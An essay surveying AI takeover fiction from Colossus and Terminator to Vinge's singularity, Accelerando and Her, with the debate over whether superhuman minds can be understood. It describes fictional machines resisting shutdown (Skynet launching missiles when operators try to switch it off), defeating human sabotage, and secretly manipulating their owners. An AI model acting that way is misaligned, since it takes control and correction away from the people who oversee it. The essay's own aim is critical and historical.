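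In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computers begin their conversation with sums a small child could do, which amuses the people watching. They move on to advanced mathematics, then to mathematics that no human knows, and adopt a shared code that nobody else can read. In the novel they exchange new scientific theories faster than either side can follow. The two governments become alarmed, partly for their military secrets, and cut the line. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country and will not stop it until the line is restored. In the film Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

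The scientists try to win back control by disarming the missiles during routine maintenance. Forbin pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, so that they can talk without Colossus watching. Colossus detects the tampering. In the novel it blows up a warhead in its silo and then has a Soviet missile destroy Los Angeles. It announces that it now governs the world and has ended war, and it predicts that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" The film ends there, but Jones ended the novel with the same word as a question.

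Colossus's makers wanted protection from war and did not tell it to rule. But a computer that controls both sides' weapons can prevent war more reliably than one that controls only one side's. The makers wanted to go on governing themselves, but took this so much for granted that they did not build that requirement into the machine. Like Sledge, and for a similar reason, they had left no way to change it.

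The private code is the part of the story closest to Vinge's later idea of minds beyond human understanding, but it covers only the computers' scientific work. Colossus explains its political aims in plain English that anyone can understand, using a voice synthesizer in the film.

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also begins with Cold War computers. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build one underground because a third world war has become too large for human commanders. One of the computers becomes conscious, merges with the others, takes the name AM and uses their plans for killing the enemy to kill everyone except five people. It stops the five from ageing, and by the time of the main action it has been torturing them for 109 years. AM hates people because they gave it vast knowledge but no ability to move about or create anything.

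AM is almost as powerful as a god, but its feelings are easy to recognise, and Ellison compared it to an unloved child whose family ignores it. It can also make mistakes. AM prevents its prisoners from killing themselves, but the narrator, Ted, realises that it cannot act quickly enough to stop them from killing one another. He and another prisoner, Ellen, kill the rest with spears of ice, and he then kills her. AM takes revenge by turning Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

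James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is the best-known takeover story. Its distributors added an acknowledgement of Ellison's work to the credits after he complained that the film resembled a television script he wrote in the 1960s. In the film, Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains the takeover to Sarah Connor, a waitress in Los Angeles, in only a few sentences. The military had trusted Skynet, a network of defence computers, to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". After the nuclear war, its machines hunted down survivors until Sarah's son John led the humans to victory. Skynet then sent a robot disguised as a man to kill Sarah before John could be born. This robot, with its metal skeleton and red eyes, became a standard picture in news about AI.

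*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet came to attack people. A company called Cyberdyne develops a new type of processor by studying the remains of the first film's robot, so Skynet's existence depends on a machine that it will later build. Bombers fitted with the new computers fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress funds Skynet, which takes over decisions about strategic defence from people. The system starts work on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate and becomes aware of itself on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

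The first two *Terminator* films give slightly different reasons for Skynet's attack on humanity. In the first, Skynet extends its definition of the enemy to include everybody. In the second, it responds to an attempt to shut it down. The second reason is easier to explain, since a defence system that treats any attack on itself as hostile would have to be told that its operators are an exception. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) concludes instead that nobody can win a nuclear war.

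Skynet goes from a new piece of equipment to the destroyer of most of civilisation in 25 days, far less than the ages that Butler imagined. The *Terminator* films are poor evidence of how fast fictional takeovers were before the singularity idea, though, because Good's paper was nineteen years old when the first film appeared, and Vinge had published his article in *Omni* the year before. Speed also matters less to the plot than Reese's description suggests, because after its instant decision Skynet fights human soldiers on the ground for some thirty years and loses.

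### Lem's Golem XIV

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who praised the central idea of "The Evitable Conflict" in his study of science fiction, wrote about a war computer that refuses to do its job. He published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The book has almost no plot. It consists of two lectures by the computer, along with invented documents that include a foreword, a warning from the Pentagon and instructions for people speaking to the machine for the first time.

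The Pentagon has built a long series of increasingly intelligent computers to help it fight wars. Golem XIV, one of the last, becomes so intelligent that it loses interest in military work, which it finds logically inconsistent. It prefers to lecture on humanity's place in evolution and on its own mind. It uses graphs to show how far its intellect exceeds Newton's or Einstein's, and how far another computer, Honest Annie, has surpassed Golem. Golem can raise its own intelligence but has paused on purpose, because if it went much further it could no longer talk to people.

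Lem could not set down the thoughts of a mind far beyond any human being's, but he could write a lecture in which such a mind simplifies its thoughts for a human audience. He said that Golem shared only one trait with people, a cool and purely intellectual curiosity. It has no grudge like AM's, and it does not want to look after people or rule them. People therefore lose nothing to it except their belief that they are the most intelligent beings on earth, even though its mind is stranger than that of any machine in the takeover stories of the period.

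In the afterword, dated 2047, a scientist named Popp recalls that a colleague had hoped to add a third part to the book, made up of the computer's answers to yes-or-no questions. Golem XIV stopped communicating before that could happen, and Popp does not know why.

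## The case that superhuman machines changed the story

When Golem XIV stops speaking, Lem no longer has to invent thoughts for a mind greater than his own. Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty at the start of his career and later built a general argument on it. He reasoned that if machines far cleverer than people are coming soon, a writer who works out the future carefully will reach a point beyond which he can describe nothing.

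### The sequel that Campbell turned down

Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in March 1966 in *Analog*, the magazine formerly called *Astounding*. Its hero is a chimpanzee who escapes from a laboratory. Scientists have raised him to human intelligence by linking his brain to a computer. Vinge could write the chimpanzee's thoughts because he knew from experience what human intelligence is like.

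The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get such a link. By Vinge's account, he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, who still edited the magazine. Campbell began his rejection letter by saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story.

Campbell had faced the problem in "The Last Evolution", where machines surpass people in a single night. He got around it by making the narrator an outdated machine and describing only what an onlooker could see, such as a golden sphere defeating a fleet. A story with the improved human as its hero would have had to show that character's thoughts.

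Vinge made this difficulty public in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for *Omni* whose main sentences are reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the change to the centre of a black hole. He wrote that the prospect already troubled several science fiction writers because it made a realistic story about an interstellar future impossible. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

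Vinge used this method himself in *The Peace War* (1984), in which a worldwide authority suppresses advanced technology after a catastrophic war. More than twenty years after the *Omni* piece, *Reason* magazine asked him what might prevent the singularity, and he named nuclear war between nations as the most likely threat to civilisation.

By 1993 Vinge had a fuller version of the argument, about "hard" science fiction, whose authors try to respect known science and work out what technology may really do. Stapledon could place his superhuman beings millions of years away and fill the time before them with recognisable people. If such beings are only decades away, writers do not have that time to fill. Settling other planets would probably take longer than that, so the settlers would not be human in any sense a novelist could use. Vinge regretted that even interplanetary empires now seemed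 to belong to the post-human future, as only galactic ones once had. This "opaque wall" depends on when superhuman machines arrive, and writers would still have plenty of future to write about if that took a thousand years.

### A change that takes days

Vinge based his argument for speed on a comparison between people and animals. Natural selection tests new solutions on living creatures over many generations. People can imagine the results of several plans and reject the bad ones without trying them, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such tests at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. They could also work on building better minds, and each better mind would need less time to build the next one.

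He expected the start to surprise even the researchers, who might be adjusting a few settings on a machine whose earlier versions had done nothing interesting. He could describe what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two later, only by comparing it to the rise of humankind.

In notes he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades or even more than a century. He much preferred a soft takeoff because people could plan for it and experiment along the way. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states. Decades' worth of ordinary spying might be squeezed into the last few hours, and both governments might surrender all human judgement to machines with very destructive goals.

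A hard takeoff lasting a few hundred hours leaves little room for the plots of the older stories, because most people would barely have heard the news before it was over. Čapek's characters have ten years between the first and second acts in which to stop the factory, and Forbin has time to fake a love affair and plan sabotage.

The evidence for such speed was thin, as Vinge's critics told him. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. The philosopher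 Max More added that a superhuman machine would still have to wait for experiments to finish and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

These objections don't show that a hard takeoff is impossible. Hanson's figures come from a period when people did all the designing, and Vinge's argument is about what happens once they no longer do. But Vinge offered little support beyond his comparison with evolution, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed.

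Vinge was also less certain than his reputation suggests. On 16 September 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large systems. He later called this second possibility the strongest argument against his own idea and gave it a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Making hardware ten times more powerful would add a fixed amount to what software could do, and making it a million times more powerful would add only six times that amount.

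### Faster minds and better minds

Speed alone would not produce the wall. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a human kind of mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. It could spend weeks choosing each word of a conversation, and people would have little chance of outwitting it. But a patient enough person could follow a record of its thoughts, because a person could have taken each step. A takeover by such a mind would be very fast but fairly easy to explain afterward.

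"Strong superhumanity" is different because extra time does not help. Vinge's dog could think dog thoughts for a thousand years and get no closer to a human insight, and a transcript of human thought would be useless to it. If people stand in the same relation to a strongly superhuman mind, they could have unlimited time and a complete record of its thinking and still not know what it was doing.

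Vinge tried to explain what might make such a mind so strange. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. Superhuman minds could exchange them at many speeds, some far higher, and he thought this would weaken the boundary between one mind and another. Parts of a self could be copied or merged. Self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand, so one huge mind might become a dozen smaller ones within a day. In a post to the 1998 discussion, he compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child, who is in one sense an improved embryo, though that description leaves out nearly everything.

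Readers of the older stories know whose plans they are following. Radius in *R.U.R.* wants to give orders, Ellison's AM wants revenge, and each remains the same character throughout. A strongly superhuman mind may not have lasting goals, because it is unclear how long it would remain the same mind.

Vinge thought good and evil too simple a frame for the world after the singularity because it assumes "isolated, immutable minds" that exchange very little information. People condemn a murderer partly because the victim is gone for good and the murderer is still the same person a year later, but neither has to be true of minds that can be copied and merged. Vinge still expected some kind of ethics to survive, and suggested that it might include rules for deciding whether two minds count as one, based on how much information passes between them.

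Vinge's essay "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", which he wrote for a British science fiction convention in 1996 and attached to his 1998 replies, describes how superhuman minds might compete. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so a useful solution can survive the defeat of the strain that found it. Corporations also compete, but when one fails, few people die and its knowledge usually passes to others. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of minds that works the same way, where losers keep taking part. Large minds might form to solve a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no bigger than a human mind.

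If Vinge was right, the revolt story and the succession story both describe the wrong kind of struggle, since each ends with one side dead or dying. He also suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one, because millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly. On that view, AM's hatred is a human trait that Ellison gave a machine. But bacteria share genes with other bacteria, and Vinge gave no reason why superhuman minds would include unimproved people in their exchange. He never withdrew his warning that humanity might die out.

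### What Vinge thought of Asimov's laws and *Dune*

Vinge did not think people could avoid this by building obedient machines or by refusing to build any. He called Asimov's idea of obedient machines a wonderful dream, in which a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner could satisfy "your every safe wish" and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought rivals would prefer a machine without the restrictions.

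This problem hardly arises in Asimov's stories, because one company, U.S. Robots, makes all the robots and builds the Three Laws into every one, so no competitor can offer the military a robot that will shoot people. Vinge thought the real world would have many competitors. His argument assumes that safety rules make a machine less capable, which is true only for some jobs. A rule against harming people wouldn't limit a machine that proves theorems, but it would severely limit a weapon, and it might limit a machine used in business, where almost any bold decision harms somebody.

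He also cited competition in arguing against the ban in *Dune*, and he counted artistic advantages among the temptations to break it. Herbert partly agreed in his later books. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), engineers from the planet Ix sell machines that steer spaceships, work that human pilots had done for thousands of years. The religious ban has weakened because customers want what it forbids.

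Vinge still thought people had some influence over the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and pointed out that humans would be the ones to start it. They could choose the starting conditions, though he admitted that nobody might know which push was the right one.

### Writing around the wall

Vinge kept publishing novels about the far future for decades after he said such novels were impossible. In his 2003 notes he wrote that science fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible, or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He had invented two of the best tricks himself, and he thought readers could sort modern space adventures by the trick each author used.

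*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a sequel to *The Peace War*, in which scientists learn to make "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops. Some people are inside bobbles in the early twenty-third century when everyone else on earth disappears. They come out to find empty cities, and some fifty million years later a few hundred of them gather to start the human race again. They argue about what happened to the others. One believes that aliens killed them. Another, who left only shortly before the disappearance, thinks that humanity turned into something greater. He had worked in such close mental contact with his colleagues that he feels crippled without them.

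Vinge's plot is a murder mystery. Someone sabotages the equipment so that one of the group's leaders, Marta Korolev, stays outside when everybody else jumps forward in time, and she lives alone for forty years on an earth without people. A detective finds out who did it, and the motive is a human one, but he never learns for certain what became of humanity, so the singularity remains a gap in the historical record.

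In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can arise only far from the centre of the galaxy, because the laws of nature vary with distance from it. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, nothing can travel faster than light and no machine can become much more intelligent than a person. The Beyond, further out, has fast ships and clever automation. Past it is the Transcend, where godlike minds called Powers appear. Most Powers soon lose interest in lesser beings, and the scholars who study them call their subject applied theology.

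The novel is also a takeover story. Human researchers at the lower edge of the Transcend open an archive billions of years old and wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which spreads through the Beyond and takes direct control of whole populations. Some of the researchers escape with a device that can stop it. The device extends the Slow Zone outwards over the Blight, which also cuts off many innocent civilisations. People survive because the part of the galaxy where superhuman thought is possible has shrunk.

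Vinge called the Zones "a playing field" for trying out different possibilities. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, and Salon (1999) noted that the singularity was prominently absent. Technical progress there levels off after a few centuries, and people remember the twentieth century's hopes as failed dreams. Readers of the earlier novel know the reason, which, as SF Encyclopedia notes, the characters never discover. Vinge could write a traditional space adventure only by supposing that his own prediction of a singularity had failed.

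Greg Bear took the opposite approach in "Blood Music" (1983) and described the change from the inside. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a biotechnology company, makes some of his own white blood cells intelligent. When his employers order him to destroy them, he injects them into his body. The cells multiply, learn, and begin to rebuild him. They take his body for the whole universe until they discover something outside it. His friend Edward, a doctor who narrates the story, kills him to try to stop the spread, but the cells have already passed to Edward and his wife. Edward keeps narrating in ordinary English as his body and his wife's grow together.

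Bear's method lets the reader feel the speed, but it works only while enough of Edward remains to speak, so the story stops soon after the new minds take over. Vinge wrote in 1993 that Bear's changes happen in a matter of hours, but in 2003 he wrote that they take a few hundred hours, which would be nearer to two weeks. Even the longer figure is extremely short by the standards of Butler or Wright.

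Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) begins before the singularity and continues through it. Its nine linked stories follow three generations of one family during and after the twenty-first century. Machines take apart the inner planets and turn them into computers. The computers' inhabitants, whom the humans call the Vile Offspring, descend partly from automated companies and run an economy too complicated for unaltered people to take part in. The family moves out to Saturn and later has to leave the solar system.

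Stross follows the people left behind. He often describes the superhuman economy through measurements, such as the average computing power per gram of the solar system, because nobody in the family could say what the computers are thinking about. He also makes one superhuman mind a character, the family's robot cat, Aineko, which becomes far more intelligent than its owners and manipulates them for decades while they keep treating it as a pet. The reader learns how much the cat has arranged only late in the book.

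In *R.U.R.*, Radius explains himself on stage, and Colossus broadcasts its terms to the world. Vinge, Bear and Stross keep the greatest minds out of sight, end the story when it reaches them, or show them only in disguise. This is good evidence that the prospect of superhuman minds changed how some writers built their plots, in the ways one would expect from Vinge's argument.

### Can people know what such a mind wants?

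A change of technique does not prove that the wall is real. Vinge made the claim in its boldest form in a 1995 interview, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (Elon/Pew Predictions Database). In the same interview, which appears in Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he used the idea to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, which may have become too strange for people to interact with.

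This claim goes much further than saying that nobody could predict what a superhuman mind will do next. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves, because if he could, he would be a champion too. He can still predict that he will lose, because he knows the champion is trying to win. Similarly, nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" can check the Machines' calculations, yet Susan Calvin works out that they are protecting humanity by protecting themselves.

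Several people in the 1998 discussion made this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superhuman machine would get its values from the people who built it, unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about the world it would create. He also saw a contradiction in Vinge's position. With his avalanche comparison, Vinge encourages people to try to steer life after the singularity. But if nothing can be known about that life, they have no reason to try, because they couldn't tell whether a given action would help.

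Hanson disputed the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. People can, so they can reason in general terms about minds unlike their own, including more capable ones, and he expected that others could explain even new concepts to them. The step from goldfish to human may therefore happen only once.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to take the moderate view more seriously. He could now imagine a superhuman being whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's, but whose extraordinary intuition drew on vast amounts of information that it never consciously examined. Such a being would be far more creative than any person, but fairly easy for people to picture. He settled on the more modest claim that progress under superhuman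 minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past.

The best test of the animal comparison is in the posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), where the programmer Hal Finney asked what it would mean for an insect to predict human behaviour. A butterfly has no understanding in the human sense, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world in which a person is a large animal to avoid. That model is limited but correct, since some people do catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better, living off people without knowing what people are. Finney concluded that humans might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding superhuman thought.

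A defender of Vinge can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that a rough model can be right about everything it covers and leave out the event that matters most. A butterfly knows enough to dodge a net, but it cannot know that somebody plans to cover its meadow with a car park, and that is what will kill it. A correct statement of the machine's aim would not help much either. Everyone in "With Folded Hands" can read the aim printed on the humanoids' chests, and nobody guesses from it that the humanoids will perform brain surgery on unhappy people. The gap between the words of an aim and its results should be even wider for a mind that sees more possible actions than people do.

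This reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the 1995 interview, namely that people would be badly and perhaps fatally surprised. That claim gives a novelist no particular reason to despair, because characters can be surprised by a mind whose purpose the author knows. Only Vinge's conjecture that superhuman minds might merge and divide would make the purpose itself hard to state.

The superhuman minds in his own fiction mostly have goals that people can understand. The Blight is older and far more intelligent than anyone who fights it, and its methods are beyond them, but they can easily see that it wants to expand and to destroy the one device that could stop it. Colossus, with its missiles and its plans for the human race, had much the same priorities.

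## The case that the singularity is an old story retold

Critics of the singularity idea find resemblances like the one between Vinge's Blight and Colossus throughout its history. Some think the idea is the Christian hope for the end of the world with computers in God's place. Others point out that science fiction had sudden and baffling machines long before Vinge's talk.

### The Rapture for nerds

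The best-known version of the religious criticism is a joke from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), "the Rapture for nerds". Ellen Ngwethu, a soldier in a force that protects humanity from the Outwarders, uses the phrase to mock these enemies, who have become superhuman machine intelligences. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, describes the soldiers as planning a first strike on a godlike enemy whose goals they cannot understand. The plot partly contradicts the joke, because the Outwarders did become superhuman and turn out to be conscious beings rather than empty programs.

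MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In the online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. Other writers changed it to "the rapture of the nerds", as in The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007), and Doctorow and Stross used that version as the title of a comic novel.

Stross also argued this seriously, although his own *Accelerando* is one of the best-known singularity novels. In a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". Transhumanism is the belief that technology can free people from the limits of their bodies and minds. Stross traced it to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker whose disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the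 equation behind spaceflight. He also complained that the story of the singularity works only if a miracle happens at several points. Twenty years after *Accelerando*, in AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross' dark take on Silicon Valley 'religion'*, he said such beliefs arise when bright former Christians interested in technology "reinvent religion".

Critics make the same charge against people who expect machines to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) accuses Yudkowsky of confusing an ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity".

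### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he named three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about intelligent machines, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

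Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds parallels between religious apocalypses and the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as the Book of Revelation, God will soon defeat evil, set up a kingdom that lasts for ever and give the saved glorified bodies. In their books, the enemy is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Evolution takes God's place, and its victory is just as certain, because Kurzweil believes a "Law of Accelerating Returns" makes progress exponential. People then copy their minds into machines and live for ever as software, and they can bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

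Geraci wants to explain why these authors' ideas became so popular in the West. He does not accuse them of hiding a faith. Almost all of them reject the God of the Bible, and Kurzweil openly calls his work a spiritual quest. Geraci uses Japan as a contrast. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Robots could be part of religious life there without being expected to end the world.

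Geraci's comparison only partly fits takeover fiction. Moravec and Kurzweil promise that people will join the machines, while takeover stories are about losing to them. Geraci notes that novelists such as Stross and Doctorow borrow the singularity and look for what could go wrong with it, though he thinks they still make the idea familiar and comfortable.

Vinge is also an awkward fit, because Revelation describes the coming kingdom at length, whereas he wrote in the 1998 discussion that his claim left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified".

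The comparison is also rather easy to make. If Kurzweil's immortality counts as heaven and Yudkowsky's extinction as doomsday, then almost any forecast of enormous change would fit, including warnings about nuclear war.

### Ancestry and evidence

A forecast's religious origins do not make it false. Readers of Stross's blog made this objection when he first wrote about Fyodorov. *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a forum post about his article, suspects him of arguing from guilt by association and asks whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Geraci would probably agree, since he says his account holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. He also doubts the predictions, but for a different reason. *Engineering Prophecies* argues that the leap from better email software to godlike machines is much greater than its proponents admit.

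Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, breaks Vinge's claim into the steps a critic would have to attack: human-level computers, rapid self-improvement, and a world changed beyond recognition. Whether each step is true doesn't depend on what early Christians believed. The philosopher David Chalmers set out a similar argument in numbered premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected. In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics, only three of whom had engaged with the premises in detail.

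One of those three, Selmer Bringsjord, also makes a version of the religious charge that does not depend on the idea's origins. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither reasoning nor observation supports the singularity, and that its believers are therefore "fideists", people who believe on faith alone. Answering this objection requires evidence for the singularity.

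Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* makes much the same case with a list of failed forecasts. In 1957 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected machines with general human intelligence in three to eight years. Both forecasts were badly wrong, but a computer did beat the world champion thirty years after Simon's deadline, so a missed date does not show that an event is impossible. The article also argues that AI was only producing better specialised systems, such as a chess program that could do nothing else. That was fair when the article appeared, but the leading systems now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

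Ancestry still matters in one way, because most people cannot check the technical argument and have to rely on its supporters' confidence. If some supporters are confident because they badly want to live for ever, their confidence is weaker evidence. That is a good reason to examine the three steps more carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

### Machine gods before Vinge

Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, argues that science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s had already imagined machines that might suddenly pass beyond human understanding or control. His shortest example, about a page long, is Fredric Brown's "Answer," published in 1954, eleven years before Good's paper. Engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one, and a man asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it answers. Another man jumps for the switch, but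 a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut, so humans lose control within seconds.

Hipple also finds computers that pass for gods in several episodes of the television series *Star Trek* (1966–1969). In "The Return of the Archons", the computer Landru has ruled a docile population for at least six thousand years. In "The Apple", villagers serve the machine Vaal, which controls their weather and keeps them healthy and childless. Captain Kirk persuades Landru that it is harming its people, and it destroys itself. He has Vaal destroyed. The episodes are mostly about how readily people worship power, and the computers' reasoning is simple enough for Kirk to defeat in an argument.

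Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, agrees in the Los Angeles Review of Books that writers had published many stories about machines surpassing people since the 1940s. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened and was the industrial revolution, though he calls this a "semi-crank pet notion". In his account, it made technology unpredictable, transformed how people lived, removed old limits of distance, and was over by the end of 1918. On that view, Butler was living through a singularity when he wrote his letter in 1863. But Shalizi's version leaves out superhuman minds, which Vinge thought essential.

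Chalmers gives the best evidence against the claim that nothing changed. He considered the older science fiction that Damien Broderick had collected as forerunners of the singularity and found that most of it features minds greater than human ones, but very few of the stories focus on an intelligence explosion. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" comes closest. In Brown's "Answer", by contrast, people build the giant computer in one step and it never improves itself. But Chalmers also found less of an intelligence explosion in Vinge's own fiction than he expected, so this feature doesn't separate the new stories from the old ones very well.

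### Three films made after Vinge's talk

In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, a programmer called Neo learns that his world is a simulation and that the real date is about two centuries later. His guide, Morpheus, explains that people built an artificial intelligence in the early twenty-first century and went to war with the machines that came from it. Nobody remembers which side attacked first. People blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines now grow human beings in pods for electricity, using the simulation to keep them quiet.

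A program called Agent Smith tells the captured Morpheus that the first simulation was a perfect world without suffering, but human minds would not accept it and whole "crops" of people died. Smith also compares humanity to the dinosaurs and says the future belongs to machines, which is Butler's argument made by one of the machines that won. Neo dies, comes back to life and defeats the agents. In the third film (2003) he bargains with the machines for peace. The story is full of religious hope, but the hope is for a prophesied human saviour, and the machines are the enemy.

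*Transcendence* (2014), directed by Wally Pfister, refers to the singularity by name. Anti-technology activists shoot Will Caster, an AI researcher, with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn and a friend copy his mind into a computer, and Evelyn connects it to the internet. Over about two years it builds a laboratory in the desert and invents microscopic machines that heal injured people and link them to its mind. The government and the activists join forces to attack it with a computer virus. Evelyn realises that the machine really is Will and that he has been cleaning the planet because she once dreamed of doing it. He accepts the virus, which also shuts down the internet and the power supply around the world.

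In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, installs an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Months later he learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and loves 641 of them. The systems have been improving themselves together. Samantha tells him that being with him is like reading a book she loves, except that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. Then all the systems leave, without a war, for a place she cannot describe to him.

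### Twelve works compared

Comparing the speed of takeovers requires fixed rules for when a takeover starts and ends, as *Colossus* shows. Timing starts when the president puts the computer in charge of the missiles. By Popular Science's account, Colossus and its Soviet counterpart merge within minutes, but the two governments can still cut the line between them, so people have not yet lost control. They lose it when missiles are in the air and both governments give in. The film gives no dates, but events follow so closely that "days" is a reasonable estimate. A stricter rule could end the count when the sabotage plot fails, which would add some weeks.

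Colossus is trying to do the job its makers gave it, which is to prevent war. People can follow its politics but not its science, so they understand its reasons only in part. They lose, although Forbin is still defying it at the end.

| Work | Time from the machine's arrival to the end of human control | Can people follow its reasons? | Its motive | Do people win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter (1863) and *Erewhon* (1872) | Ages, as a prediction | Mostly | Fuel, repairs, offspring | Yes, in the novel |
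| *R.U.R.* (1920) | About thirty years, then weeks or months of killing | Yes | To be masters | No |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Days, in one town | Yes | To protect people | No |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Years? | Partly | To protect humanity | No |
| *Colossus* (1966, film 1970) | Days? | Politics yes, science no | To prevent war | No |
| "Blood Music" (1983) | Hours to two weeks | Partly | To explore and rebuild their surroundings | No |
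| *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | 25 days | Yes | To survive | Yes, after some thirty years |
| *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Unknown | Yes | To survive | Partly, by a truce in 2003 |
| *Accelerando* (2005) | Decades | No | Economic growth? | No, but some escape |
| *Her* (2013) | Never | Partly | Curiosity | No contest |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | Never completely | Not until the end | To heal the world for his wife | Yes, at great cost |

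Several answers are doubtful. Asimov doesn't say how long the Machines took to become indispensable. The range for "Blood Music" comes from Vinge's two different descriptions of it. *Marooned in Realtime* may not contain a takeover at all. "Economic growth" for *Accelerando* describes what its computers do, which may not be why they do it. In *Her*, people never lose control of their future, so it is a singularity story without a machine takeover.

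If Vinge's idea had produced a new kind of story, takeovers in the later works should be faster and harder to understand, but they are not consistently faster. The humanoids take over Underhill's town in days in a 1947 story, and Brown's computer takes over in seconds in a 1954 one, while the singularity in *Accelerando* takes three generations. However, the humanoids are already fully developed when they arrive, whereas the machines' minds in *Accelerando* keep improving and the human characters gradually fall behind.

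The machines did become harder to understand, but in very few works. Only two of the twelve, *Marooned in Realtime* and *Accelerando*, have a plain "no" in that column, and both are novels about the singularity. Mixed answers go back to 1950. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, published in 1986, is also the first of the twelve without a motive that can be stated in a few words.

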